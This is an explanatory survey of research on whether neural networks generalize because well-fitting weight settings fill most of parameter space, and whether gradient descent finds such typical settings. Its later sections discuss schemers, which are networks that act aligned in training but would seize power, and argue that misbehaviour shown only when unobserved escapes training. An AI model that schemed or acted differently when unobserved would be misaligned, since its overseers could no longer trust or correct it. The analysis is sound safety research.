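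The underestimation problem affects these comparisons too. In 1,000 dimensions, random directions give a distance of 1.41 for the ellipsoid above and 2 for a ball of radius 2. This makes the ball look about 10<sup>153</sup> times as large as the ellipsoid, when the ellipsoid is actually about 10<sup>199</sup> times as large as the ball. A poisoned network could therefore appear to have less volume because it is more sensitive in typical directions, even if a few very flat directions gave it more. The experiments don't rule this out, but preconditioning, which reduces the problem, didn't reverse the result.

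#### Small volume without poisoning

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the comparison to other image sets. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3 per cent of the training data was enough to shrink the volume noticeably, except in a few runs that added only a small number of them.

They also found that some of the best networks have small volumes. They trained one set of networks on 60 handwritten digits and another on 60,000, then measured the volume of weight settings around each network that still fit the same 60 digits. The networks trained on 60,000 digits had less volume, but they classified about 98 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with about 68 per cent for the networks trained on 60. A small volume therefore shows that a network is unusual among those that fit a given set of data, not that it generalizes badly. Both poisoning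 and a lot of extra training data can make a network unusual in this way.

In another experiment, on arithmetic with remainders, Fan and colleagues kept training a network long after it fitted its data. The volume shrank steadily while accuracy on new problems rose sharply. They suggest that the final network uses a simple method that needs finely tuned weights. If so, volume in parameter space is an imperfect guide to how simple a network's computation is.

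### The local learning coefficient

Researchers also measure how quickly the volume shrinks as the limit gets stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a trained network in which the error is less than c above its lowest value there. For small c,

V(c) ~ c<sup>λ</sup>

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. (Their full definition allows an extra factor that is a power of log(1/c).) It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

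If the error rises with the square of the distance in each of d directions, then the region's width in each direction is proportional to √c. Its volume is proportional to c<sup>d/2</sup>, so λ is d/2. A direction that has no effect on the error adds nothing to λ. Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights:

| Error | Volume for small c | λ | Effect of making c 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
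| w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² | proportional to c | 1 | Volume falls 10,000-fold |
| w<sub>1</sub>²w<sub>2</sub>⁴ | proportional to c<sup>1/4</sup> | 1/4 | Volume falls 10-fold |

The second error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so many changes to the weights don't increase it. In terms of description length, specifying the region takes λ more bits each time c is halved. A network with a low λ is simpler in this sense, even if it has as many weights as one with a high λ.

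To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues let the weights wander around their trained values, with random noise pushing them about while the error and an artificial spring pull them back. They then calculate

λ ≈ (N / ln N) × (average error while wandering − error at the trained weights)

where N is the number of training examples. The less the error rises, the lower the estimate. They used this on an image classifier trained with different settings. Larger steps and smaller batches both gave a lower λ and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks ended with almost no training error.

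Unlike volume, λ doesn't depend on the coordinates, so it avoids one of the main problems with counting weight settings. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates can change the region's volume, but it stretches small regions around the same point by nearly the same factor, so the exponent λ stays the same.

λ doesn't measure how large the region is. In a thousand dimensions, a bowl-shaped valley twice as wide as another has 2<sup>1000</sup> times the volume but the same λ of 500. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains a small λ as meaning that more of the nearby weight settings reach a similarly low error. This is guaranteed only when c is small enough. Suppose one region has volume c and another has volume 0.001 × c<sup>1/4</sup>. The second has the lower λ, but at c = 0.01 it is about 30 times smaller than the first, and it becomes larger only when c is below 0.0001.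 The probability of drawing a network at random depends on the volume at a realistic value of c.

Scherlis and Belrose found that Pythia's volume shrank as if λ were n/2, its highest possible value, whereas studies of the local learning coefficient find lower values. They suggest this is because they measured KL divergence instead of training error, or because the starting distribution limits how much very flat directions can contribute. Their method may also be responsible. In a random direction, the sensitive weights determine how far one can move before reaching the limit on KL divergence, and that distance grows with the square root of the limit. The method raises the distance to the power n, which gives an exponent of n/2 even if a third of the weights have no effect and the true exponent is therefore at most n/3.

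## What typical weight settings that fit the training data do

Guess & Check is a direct way to find out how most weight settings that fit the training data behave. It draws settings from a starting distribution until one fits the data. Measuring the volume around one trained network can't answer the same question, because that network may be unusual.

The setting it ends with is a fair draw from all the settings that fit. To see why, let p be the probability that a single draw fits the data. Take any group of settings, such as those that score above 90 per cent on new examples, and let a be the probability that a single draw fits the data and also belongs to that group. The procedure ends at the k-th draw with a member of the group if the first k − 1 draws fail and the next one succeeds, which has probability (1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup>a. Adding this up over every k gives

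a + (1 − p)a + (1 − p)²a + … = a/p

The probability that Guess & Check returns a setting from a given group is the group's conditional probability, given that a setting fits. Guess & Check does not select for performance on new data beyond requiring a fit, so its average score on new data is the average score of all fitting settings, weighted by the starting distribution.

According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, generalize well. This could mean only that networks found by Guess & Check beat chance on new data, or that they do as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Much of the dispute comes from the difference between these claims.

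Testing either one takes a lot of computation, because Guess & Check needs 1/p draws on average. If a network's answers to yes-or-no questions were coin tosses, fitting 32 examples would take about 4 billion draws. With ten possible answers and 600 examples, it would take 10<sup>600</sup> draws. Real networks are less random, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of examples, so the first experiments used tiny training sets.

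### Why fitting can be enough

There is a simple argument for expecting Guess & Check to work at all. Suppose the correct labels follow some rule, and a randomly drawn weight setting computes exactly that rule with probability s. Call a setting bad if it gets more than 10 per cent of new examples wrong.

1. A bad setting fits n randomly chosen examples with probability at most 0.9<sup>n</sup>.
2. So, averaged over possible training sets, the settings that are bad but fit have a total probability of at most 0.9<sup>n</sup>.
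3. Settings that compute the correct rule always fit, so the fitting settings have a total probability of at least s.
4. The chance that Guess & Check returns a bad setting is therefore at most 0.9<sup>n</sup>/s.

If s is 2<sup>−50</sup>, then 400 examples bring this chance below one in a thousand. The number of weights doesn't appear in the argument, so a network with billions of them can still generalize from a few hundred examples if enough of its volume computes the right rule. That is more likely when the rule is simple, because random weights are biased towards simple functions. Pakman and colleagues review several theoretical results of this kind and conclude that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias, not a rival explanation.

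The argument doesn't establish how large s is for a real network and task, or whether gradient descent does better still, so both questions need experiments.

### The first experiments

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), after trying Guess & Check on real images. They used a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with a little over 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as two handwritten digits, after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. It was far larger than the task required, and could fit the training images while getting 10,000 test images wrong. Yet Guess & Check found networks that scored about as well on new images as those trained by SGD.

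Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, calculated after rescaling every layer to a standard size. The loss is the measure of error that SGD tries to reduce. They rescaled the layers because, in a ReLU network without offsets, doubling every weight in a layer doubles the outputs but doesn't change which answer scores highest. Once the answers are right, scaling up the weights can therefore make the loss as small as one likes. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better if losses weren't matched, because most of the networks that Guess & Check finds have higher losses.

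This is a large concession because the volume hypothesis is about all the settings that fit, and most of those have high losses. Comparing networks with similar losses instead tests whether SGD has any advantage beyond reaching low losses.

Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets, using gradient-free methods that make small changes to the weights and keep the changes that help. These methods also did about as well as SGD. As the slides point out, however, this is not direct evidence for the volume hypothesis, because these methods don't sample the settings that fit the data in proportion to their volume.

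#### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the original comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and 2,000 with Guess & Check, all on the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, average accuracy on new images was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for Guess & Check. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess & Check didn't improve, because the scale of the weights doesn't affect how such a network classifies an image.

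Large starting weights make SGD stop early because they produce large outputs. Once all 16 images are on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, large outputs make the loss and its gradients almost zero, so SGD practically stops. The boundary can still be very close to some of the images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from those images.

Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that Guess & Check had found, which already classified every training image correctly. SGD improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from an ordinary start. So in this experiment, the networks SGD tends to reach occupy only a small part of the fitting volume.

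Typical networks that fit the training data therefore do better than chance here, but not as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Guessing would get 50 per cent of the images wrong, compared with 17 per cent for Guess & Check and about 4 per cent for properly started SGD. Most of the reduction in errors comes from fitting 16 images with this kind of network, and using SGD removes most of the remaining errors.

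Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network, using up to 32 digits or 24 photographs for training. Widening the layers helped SGD but made little difference to Guess & Check or to the share of random settings that fit. Adding layers made Guess & Check worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. They attribute the effect of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture, but they expect depth could help with more data. Chiang and colleagues had reported that, among networks with similar losses, wider ones do better under Guess & Check. Peleg and Hein found that this result reverses when the loss is rescaled differently.

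### Width and depth in theory

Alexander and colleagues studied width and depth in matrix factorization, a problem simple enough for proofs. The "network" is a product of several matrices, and the task is to recover a hidden matrix from partial measurements. This is possible only if the hidden matrix has some simple structure. For example, suppose the top row of a two-by-two matrix is 1 and 2, and the bottom row starts with 3. If one row is a multiple of the other, the missing entry must be 6.

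As the matrices get wider, the performance of Guess & Check provably falls to that of a draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent can still recover the hidden matrix, so it has a provable advantage here. However, as the number of matrices in the product grows, Guess & Check becomes perfect.

The behavior of products of random matrices roughly explains why. Each entry in a product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many small terms, and with suitable scaling the entries become independent, so knowing three entries of the table doesn't help predict the fourth. In a long product, each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound until one direction dominates. Every row is then almost a multiple of every other row, so three entries practically determine the fourth.

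Depth has the opposite effect here from the one Peleg and Hein found with images. A product of many matrices favours the kind of structure that makes the missing entries predictable, but a deeper image classifier won't necessarily favour the boundary between 0 and 7. The result for width may not carry over to images either. Even a very wide random network usually gives similar outputs for similar pictures, so fitting one picture helps it predict the next, whereas fitting one matrix entry doesn't help predict another if the entries are independent.

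In fact, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that typical fitting settings of ordinary ReLU networks can generalize at any fixed width, given enough data. They consider a network W units wide and D layers deep, with all its weights drawn evenly between two limits, and suppose that a smaller network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data. With n training examples, a random fitting setting is then very likely to be wrong on at most a share

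w × d × W × D / n

of new inputs, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The large network has about W² × D weights. If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 5 and d is 2, the numerator is 100,000, compared with about 10 million weights.

The proof embeds the small network inside the large one. This can be done in a great many ways, each of which leaves every weight some room to vary, so together these settings fill much more volume than the settings that fit the data but generalize badly. The guarantee also covers training data with some wrong labels, which the network is forced to fit, but the bound then grows to roughly W times the share of wrong labels. For a network 1,000 units wide, it is therefore useful only if far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The bound is also uninformative for experiments with a few hundred examples, where the formula gives a number above 1.

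### The high-entropy advantage

Physicists found more support for the volume hypothesis using methods developed to count the states of a gas or a magnet. They define entropy as the logarithm of a volume of weight settings. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) measured this entropy for a small network that separated points arranged in a spiral, and found that higher entropy went with better generalization.

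*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to four machine-learning tasks, using techniques from molecular simulation to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and performance on new data. At low training loss, the networks that took up the most volume generally did better on new data than those trained by SGD, which the paper calls the high-entropy advantage. The final version (2026) reports that the advantage is stronger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the tasks it disappears when the network is wide enough.

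*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on new data only much later. The paper compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, stuck in a poor arrangement.

This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that the volume around a network shrinks as it groks. They measured one region around one network, while entropy measures the total volume of all networks with a given accuracy, wherever they are. Many small regions of good networks can together hold more volume than a few large regions of bad ones.

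### Counting networks by their accuracy

By 2026, Peleg and Hein had found that typical networks that fit the training data were much worse than networks trained with SGD, while Yang and colleagues had found that such networks were often better. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues far more, so they set out to test training sets of sizes in between.

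The experiments used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. A network with N weights has exactly 2<sup>N</sup> settings, so "most" can mean most by count. The base model had 75,958 weights. A deeper model had slightly more, and a wider one had about twice as many. All the models sorted either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes, after training on 30, 300 or 600 images.

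They estimated the density of states, g(A, Q), which is the number of weight settings that classify A training images correctly and have accuracy Q on 10,000 test images. Among the settings that fit all the training images, the typical test accuracy is the value of Q at which g is largest.

#### Wang–Landau sampling

Random draws are useless for estimating g, because they practically never fit 600 images. A method called Wang–Landau sampling gets round this with a random walk that deliberately spends as much time on rare combinations of A and Q as on common ones. It starts by assuming that g is 1 everywhere and then repeats these steps:

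1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between 3 and 9, to get a neighbouring network.
2. Calculate the neighbour's A and Q.
3. Move to the neighbour with probability g(current)/g(neighbour), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the walk's present A and Q by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and record the visit.
5. When the visits are spread about evenly over all the combinations, replace f with its square root, clear the record and continue. Stop when f is below about 1.00001.

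If the estimate of g for some combination is too low, the walk visits that combination too often, and each visit raises the estimate. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the estimates must be roughly proportional to the true counts.

Sequences of 100 coin tosses, grouped by number of heads, are a simple example. Only one sequence has 100 heads, and about 10<sup>29</sup> have 50. Ordinary sampling would almost never find the sequence with 100 heads, but a Wang–Landau walk visits both groups equally often and recovers the ratio of their sizes.

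To make the calculation feasible, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a 10-percentage-point range around the peak. They split this range into overlapping parts among several walkers, which sometimes exchanged networks where the parts overlapped. The longest run still took 645 hours.

#### A shrinking gap

For comparison, they trained the same networks with a form of gradient descent adapted to weights that can only be 1 or −1. These are the results for the base model:

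| Images | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

For all three models and both sets of images, typical networks that fit the training data were far more accurate than guessing, which would get 10 per cent. They were less accurate than networks trained by gradient descent at every training-set size, but the gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30. It didn't always shrink steadily. For the deeper model on digits, it fell from 25.7 percentage points to 8.3 at 300 examples, then rose to 12.6 at 600.

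Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This is a plausible explanation of why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may appear from the table.

The gap in percentage points is hard to interpret because it must eventually shrink if both methods approach perfect accuracy, while the ratio of their error rates need not. With 30 examples of digits, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

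The experiments also never reached the point, reported by Yang and colleagues, where typical networks do better than trained ones. They might reach it with thousands of examples, or the difference from Yang and colleagues' results might come from the tasks, the widths or the use of two-valued weights. Wider networks usually had better typical accuracy in these experiments, but not in Peleg and Hein's.

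#### Sharper peaks

The density of fitting networks fell quickly on either side of its peak, another case of concentration, so Guess & Check would almost always return a network with close to the typical accuracy. The peak became sharper with more training data, for every model and both sets of images. Nearly all the networks that fit 600 images of digits score close to 75 per cent, so one with 88.5 per cent accuracy would be a very rare draw. If gradient descent reaches 88.5 per cent, it isn't drawing from these networks in proportion to their number, at least in these small networks.

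### How more data changes the volume

Each new training example removes the weight settings that get it wrong from the set that fits. Averaged over possible new examples, the share of the fitting volume that remains equals the average accuracy of Guess & Check. So with the base model on digits, the 31st image removes on average about 70 per cent of the networks that still fit, and the 601st removes about 25 per cent.

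More accurate networks are more likely to keep fitting the data as more is added. Consider two groups of networks that fit the data so far, one with 75 per cent accuracy and the other with 95 per cent. A network in the first group fits another hundred random images with probability 0.75<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>13</sup>, and one in the second with probability 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. The size of the second group relative to the first therefore increases by a factor of about 18 billion. Even if the second group starts as a negligible part of the volume of weight settings that fit the data, it can end up as most of it.

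Fan and colleagues observed something similar around individual networks. In image classification, networks trained on little data are surrounded by large volumes of weight settings that also fit that data, but these volumes collapse when new data include images the networks get wrong. The volumes around networks trained on more data are smaller at first but last longer as data are added, and eventually become the largest. This explains why training on a small dataset doesn't find the better networks that training on a large one does, even though those networks also fit the small dataset.

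The volume around the trained network also shrinks as the amount of training data grows. Fan and colleagues found that how far one can move from the network in a random direction before the error gets too high is roughly proportional to a power of the number of training examples. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, the power is about −0.18, so ten times as much data shortens the distance by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by about 18,000 orders of magnitude. Network designs that do better with little data tended to lose volume more slowly.

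The pattern didn't always hold for spiral-shaped data and arithmetic with remainders, where the networks that training found on larger datasets sometimes had less volume around them than others that fitted the same data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many networks like the ones training found, with a large combined volume. Their method measures one region at a time, so it can't check this.

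### What test accuracy leaves open

All of these experiments used networks that are very small by current standards, and none of the networks could understand that it was being trained or plan around that. The experiments that sampled or counted fitting networks most directly used networks with between about 10,000 and 150,000 weights and at most 600 training images. The most detailed counts come from networks whose weights can take only two values, which are rarely used in practice. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects rather than model modern training.

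The experiments also measured accuracy on images much like the training images, but good accuracy on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture easily fool image classifiers, and Chiang and colleagues' slides suggest that volume may be part of the reason. They give an example of a decision boundary with over 10,000 times as much volume as an apparently more robust alternative. If that is common, volume could make a typical network that fits the training data both accurate on ordinary pictures and easy to fool.

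More training data favours accurate networks because less accurate ones get new examples wrong. But it doesn't separate networks that behave as intended everywhere from schemers, which behave as intended in training and testing but would seize power if they had a safe opportunity. No ordinary example rules out a network in either group, so the ratio between the two groups' volumes stays what it was under the starting distribution, however much data the developers add. If the schemers had a thousand times the volume before training, they would still have a thousand times the volume after a billion examples.

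Researchers could use Wang–Landau sampling to estimate that ratio only if they had a test that could distinguish the two groups and a network large enough to contain both.

Training examples can change the ratio between the two groups' volumes only if the groups respond to them differently. Suppose a group of networks misbehaves on one input in a million, whatever the circumstances, and the developers always recognize the bad response as an error. Six hundred random examples reduce that group's volume, relative to the well-behaved networks, by 0.06 per cent, but ten million reduce it by a factor of about 22,000. The examples would not reduce the relative volume of networks that misbehave only when they can tell that nobody is checking.

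## Whether training finds typical weight settings

Guess & Check returns each kind of network that fits the training data with probability proportional to its volume, but developers don't train networks that way. Even measuring every volume perfectly would therefore not give the odds that gradient descent produces one kind rather than another. Scherlis and Belrose give a formula for what the volumes leave out in an appendix.

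### Volume and density

Take two regions of parameter space, A and B, in which every network does well in training. Let V(A) be the probability that a draw from the starting distribution lands in A, which is the sense of "volume" used here. Let P(A) be the probability that training ends in A, and let D(A) be P(A) divided by V(A). D(A) is the optimizer's mean density in A. If it is 100, training is 100 times as likely to end in A as a random draw is to land there, and before training starts it is 1 everywhere. It follows that

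log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)]

This holds by definition for any training method, so the formula doesn't support either side. The volume hypothesis is a claim about the last term. In its strongest version, the density depends only on the training loss, so the last term is zero whenever A and B have the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They think a weaker version is reasonable. In this version, the volume term is larger than the density term even at the end of training, at least for suitably chosen regions.

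A density term can cancel an enormous volume term. Suppose V(A) is 10<sup>−2000</sup> and V(B) is 10<sup>−3000</sup>, so a random draw is 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely to land in A. Suppose training reaches A from half of all starting settings and B from the other half. Then P is 1/2 for both regions, D(A) is 5 × 10<sup>1999</sup> and D(B) is 5 × 10<sup>2999</sup>. In base-10 logarithms, the volume term is 1,000 and the density term is −1,000, so the odds are even.

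Training takes each starting setting to a final one, so P(A) is the volume of A's catchment, the set of starting settings from which training reaches A. (With SGD, the result also depends on the order of the training examples, and P(A) averages over it.) A narrow valley with a wide catchment ends up with a very high density, without any strange coincidence, because training squeezes many starting settings into a small space. In a network with a million weights, squeezing them 0.23 per cent more tightly in every direction raises the density by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>.

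#### The terms for schemers

Let A be the non-schemers that get high reward and B the schemers that do. Carlsmith's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of scheming amounts to odds of three to one against, so the two terms would have to add up to about 0.48 in base-10 logarithms. Nobody knows the value, or even the sign, of either term.

The volume term depends on how much of the network each kind of model leaves free to vary, which nobody has measured. The density term depends on the route training takes. If a network earns nearly full reward before it can scheme, the gradients become small and training may change its weights little after that. If it learns to scheme while its goal is still wrong, training may stop correcting the goal, because the network now scores well whatever its goal is.

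The route training takes matters even if the two groups give identical answers on every training example. In that case, more examples can't change the ratio of the groups' volumes, but they can change the route, because the networks that training passes through don't fit the data yet and different examples push them in different directions. Training data could therefore make schemers more or less likely without changing the volume ratio. As the example shows, the odds could also be moderate even if one group had astronomically more volume than the other.

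### Gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Drawing weights at random and keeping the settings that fit is a form of Bayesian inference, with the starting distribution as the prior. The best-known evidence that gradient descent does something similar comes from Mingard and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

In their main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 units learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, using 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. Then they recorded how it labelled 100 new images. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, ways to label 100 images as even or odd, so if all were equally likely, almost certainly no labelling would have come up twice.

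The comparison also requires the probability of each labelling among random weight settings that fit the data. Guess & Check is impractical with 10,000 images, so the paper estimates these probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. For these, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with several other optimizers, and with networks that classified clothing, film reviews and radar signals.

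A factor of ten is small here, because the average labelling has a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> and the common ones are more than 20 orders of magnitude above that. Volume therefore explains most of why training finds the common labellings. But a factor of ten is large when estimating risk, because it could turn odds of ten to one into even odds.

The comparison also covers only labellings common enough to turn up in a million runs. Two networks count as the same if they agree on 100 ordinary images, however differently they behave on other inputs. The experiment therefore couldn't have distinguished a schemer from a non-schemer, even if the networks had been able to scheme.

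Changing the optimizer shifts the probabilities somewhat. Mingard and colleagues also tested an idealized version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. It missed labellings that account for about a third of SGD's probability. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam and similar optimizers partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions, which might explain why they often generalize worse than plain SGD.

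Results from later tests are more mixed. The smaller volumes around poisoned networks fit the volume hypothesis, but Pakman and colleagues found that networks trained by gradient descent clearly outperform typical networks that fit the training data when there are at most 600 training examples. The gap was much smaller in the experiment with 10,000 images. This is consistent with the gap shrinking as data increases, but that experiment also used a different kind of network.

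### A valley where training ignores volume

Scherlis and Belrose work out a simple case in which volume does not predict where gradient descent ends up. The loss is a bowl that is steeper in some directions than others. In a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with very small steps multiplies the distance from the bottom by e<sup>−ht</sup> over a time t.

In a valley with curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, the settings with a loss below any given limit form an oval twice as long as it is wide. A sampler that followed volume and loss would spread its draws in the same proportions. But if the starting weights are spread equally in both directions, by t = 3 gradient descent has shrunk the spread to 0.05 of its starting value in the flatter direction and 0.000006 in the steeper one. The trained weights then form a region about 8,100 times as long as it is wide.

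Adding equal random noise in every direction fixes this, and the distribution settles into the right oval. SGD also adds noise, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient, but this noise is stronger in steeper directions, so it doesn't produce the right oval.

The distortion doesn't matter if every network in the valley behaves the same way. Scherlis and Belrose therefore suggest that the volume hypothesis might hold between valleys even though it fails inside them, so that the probability of training ending in a valley is proportional to the valley's total volume. This conjecture would be false in the example with 10<sup>1000</sup>, where the two valleys have equal catchments but very unequal volumes.

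### The binary perceptron

For a simple neural network called the binary perceptron, mathematicians have proved that almost all solutions are of one kind and that certain efficient algorithms find the other kind. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total. In the binary perceptron, every weight is 1 or −1. The task is to choose weights that give the right answer to every pattern in a random list. If we flip the signs of all the inputs in each pattern whose answer should be negative, the task becomes making every total positive. For a large network, suitable weights almost always exist up to about 0.833 patterns per weight and almost never exist beyond that.

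Most solutions have no other solution anywhere near them. A rough calculation for inputs of 1 and −1, with 1,001 weights and 300 patterns, shows why:

1. Each total is a sum of 1,001 terms that are 1 or −1, so it is an odd number, typically around 30 in size. If a solution's totals are spread like random positive ones, about 5 per cent of them equal 1. That is about 15 of the 300.
2. Flipping one weight changes every total by 2, up or down. Each of the 15 totals that equal 1 falls to −1 about half the time, and then the network gets that pattern wrong.
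3. So the new setting is still a solution with a probability of about 2<sup>−15</sup>, or one in 33,000, and there are only 1,001 weights to try flipping.

With a million weights and the same ratio of patterns to weights, about 480 totals would equal 1, and the chance that a given flip preserves the solution would be about 2<sup>−480</sup>. Flipping several weights together gives many more settings, but it also changes the totals more. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that the larger changes outweigh the extra settings until the number of flips reaches some fixed fraction of the weights. In a large network with n weights, all but a share e<sup>−c√n</sup> of the solutions have no other solution within that many flips, where c is a positive constant. This holds for any fixed ratio of patterns to weights at which solutions exist. Earlier proofs had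 covered only a symmetric version of the problem.

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, noted that several simple algorithms solved the problem quickly with up to about 0.7 patterns per weight. We might expect isolated solutions to be very hard to find, because nothing nearby shows that a search is getting close. Starting from solutions that such algorithms had found, they flipped weights at random and kept only the changes that gave another solution. These walks travelled a large part of the way across the space, which would have been impossible if the solutions had been isolated. Baldassi and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were finding rare, dense regions of solutions, though their calculations used a method from statistical physics that isn't rigorous.

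Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved part of this picture. When there are few enough patterns per weight, the solutions almost certainly include a cluster in which some pairs of solutions differ in almost every weight. Any solution in the cluster can be turned into any other by flipping one weight at a time without leaving the cluster. An algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of weights finds a solution in such a cluster with high probability. It sets the weights in rounds, using a majority vote among the patterns that the earlier weights fit worst.

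An isolated solution can't belong to such a cluster, so Gong and Li's theorem implies that the cluster contains a vanishing share of the solutions. In the formula, the volume ratio favours isolated solutions by a factor of at least e<sup>c√n</sup>, but the algorithm's density ratio favours the cluster by an even larger factor.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, studied algorithms whose output barely changes when the patterns change slightly. In large networks, such an algorithm finds an isolated solution at most about 84 per cent of the time, and if it almost always finds a solution, that solution is almost never isolated. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved a stronger result for algorithms that set the weights one at a time and never revise them. Such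 an algorithm's chance of finding an isolated solution shrinks to zero as the network grows, however much computing time it uses. Once it has set all but the last few weights, at most one setting of the rest can give an isolated solution, so it has to get every one of them right.

Neither theorem covers every efficient algorithm. Mathematicians also don't know whether the rare clusters disappear at the point where efficient algorithms stop working.

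The solutions that algorithms find can also generalize better than typical ones. Baldassi and colleagues studied a perceptron that had to imitate a second perceptron, using patterns the second had labelled. Solutions found by simple algorithms made fewer errors on new patterns than typical solutions would. In a larger network with binary weights that classified handwritten digits, accuracy on new images fell as a random walk moved the weights away from their trained values.

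So we can't infer what an algorithm will find from what almost all solutions are like, even when both facts are theorems. The example doesn't show that gradient descent on a modern network behaves this way. The solutions here are isolated because the weights can take only two values. If the weights can be any real numbers, the solutions to the same problem form a single convex region, so none is isolated.

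### The same dispute about gases

Physicists and philosophers have argued about a similar inference for much longer. If we remove a partition that confines a gas to the left half of a box, the gas spreads out and stays spread out. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann began his explanation of this by counting microstates, which are complete specifications of every molecule's position and velocity. A litre of air contains about 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, so the share of arrangements with all of them in the left half is about 1 in 10<sup>8 × 10<sup>21</sup></sup>. In almost all microstates, the gas looks evenly spread through the box, which is its equilibrium.

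In 2001, the mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein defended a modern version of this explanation, in which the gas reaches equilibrium because almost all of its microstates are equilibrium ones. The philosophers Jos Uffink (2007) and Roman Frigg (2009) objected that the size of a region doesn't make anything move towards it. If the molecules were frozen in place, the number of possible arrangements would be the same, but the gas would stay in the left half for ever. Uffink pointed out that the states a system passes through in its lifetime have zero volume, so almost all states lie off its path, yet the system never leaves it. On this view, a proper explanation has to show that the laws of motion carry the gas to equilibrium.

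Defenders reply that the explanation depends on the laws of motion as well as on size. They claim that almost all the microstates in which the gas fills the left half will evolve towards equilibrium under the actual laws. There are exceptions. If we could reverse every molecule's velocity just after the gas had spread out, it would gather in the left half again. But such arrangements are an extremely small share of the possible ones. Dustin Lazarovici and Paula Reichert argued in 2015 that the equilibrium region is so large that the laws need hardly any special features, and that critics who demand strict mathematical properties of the motion ask for too much.

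Both sides need a claim about where the dynamics leads from almost all starting points. For neural networks, the corresponding claim is that training leads to a certain kind of behaviour from almost all starting weights. Researchers can test this without measuring any volumes by training many networks from different starting weights, as Mingard and colleagues did.

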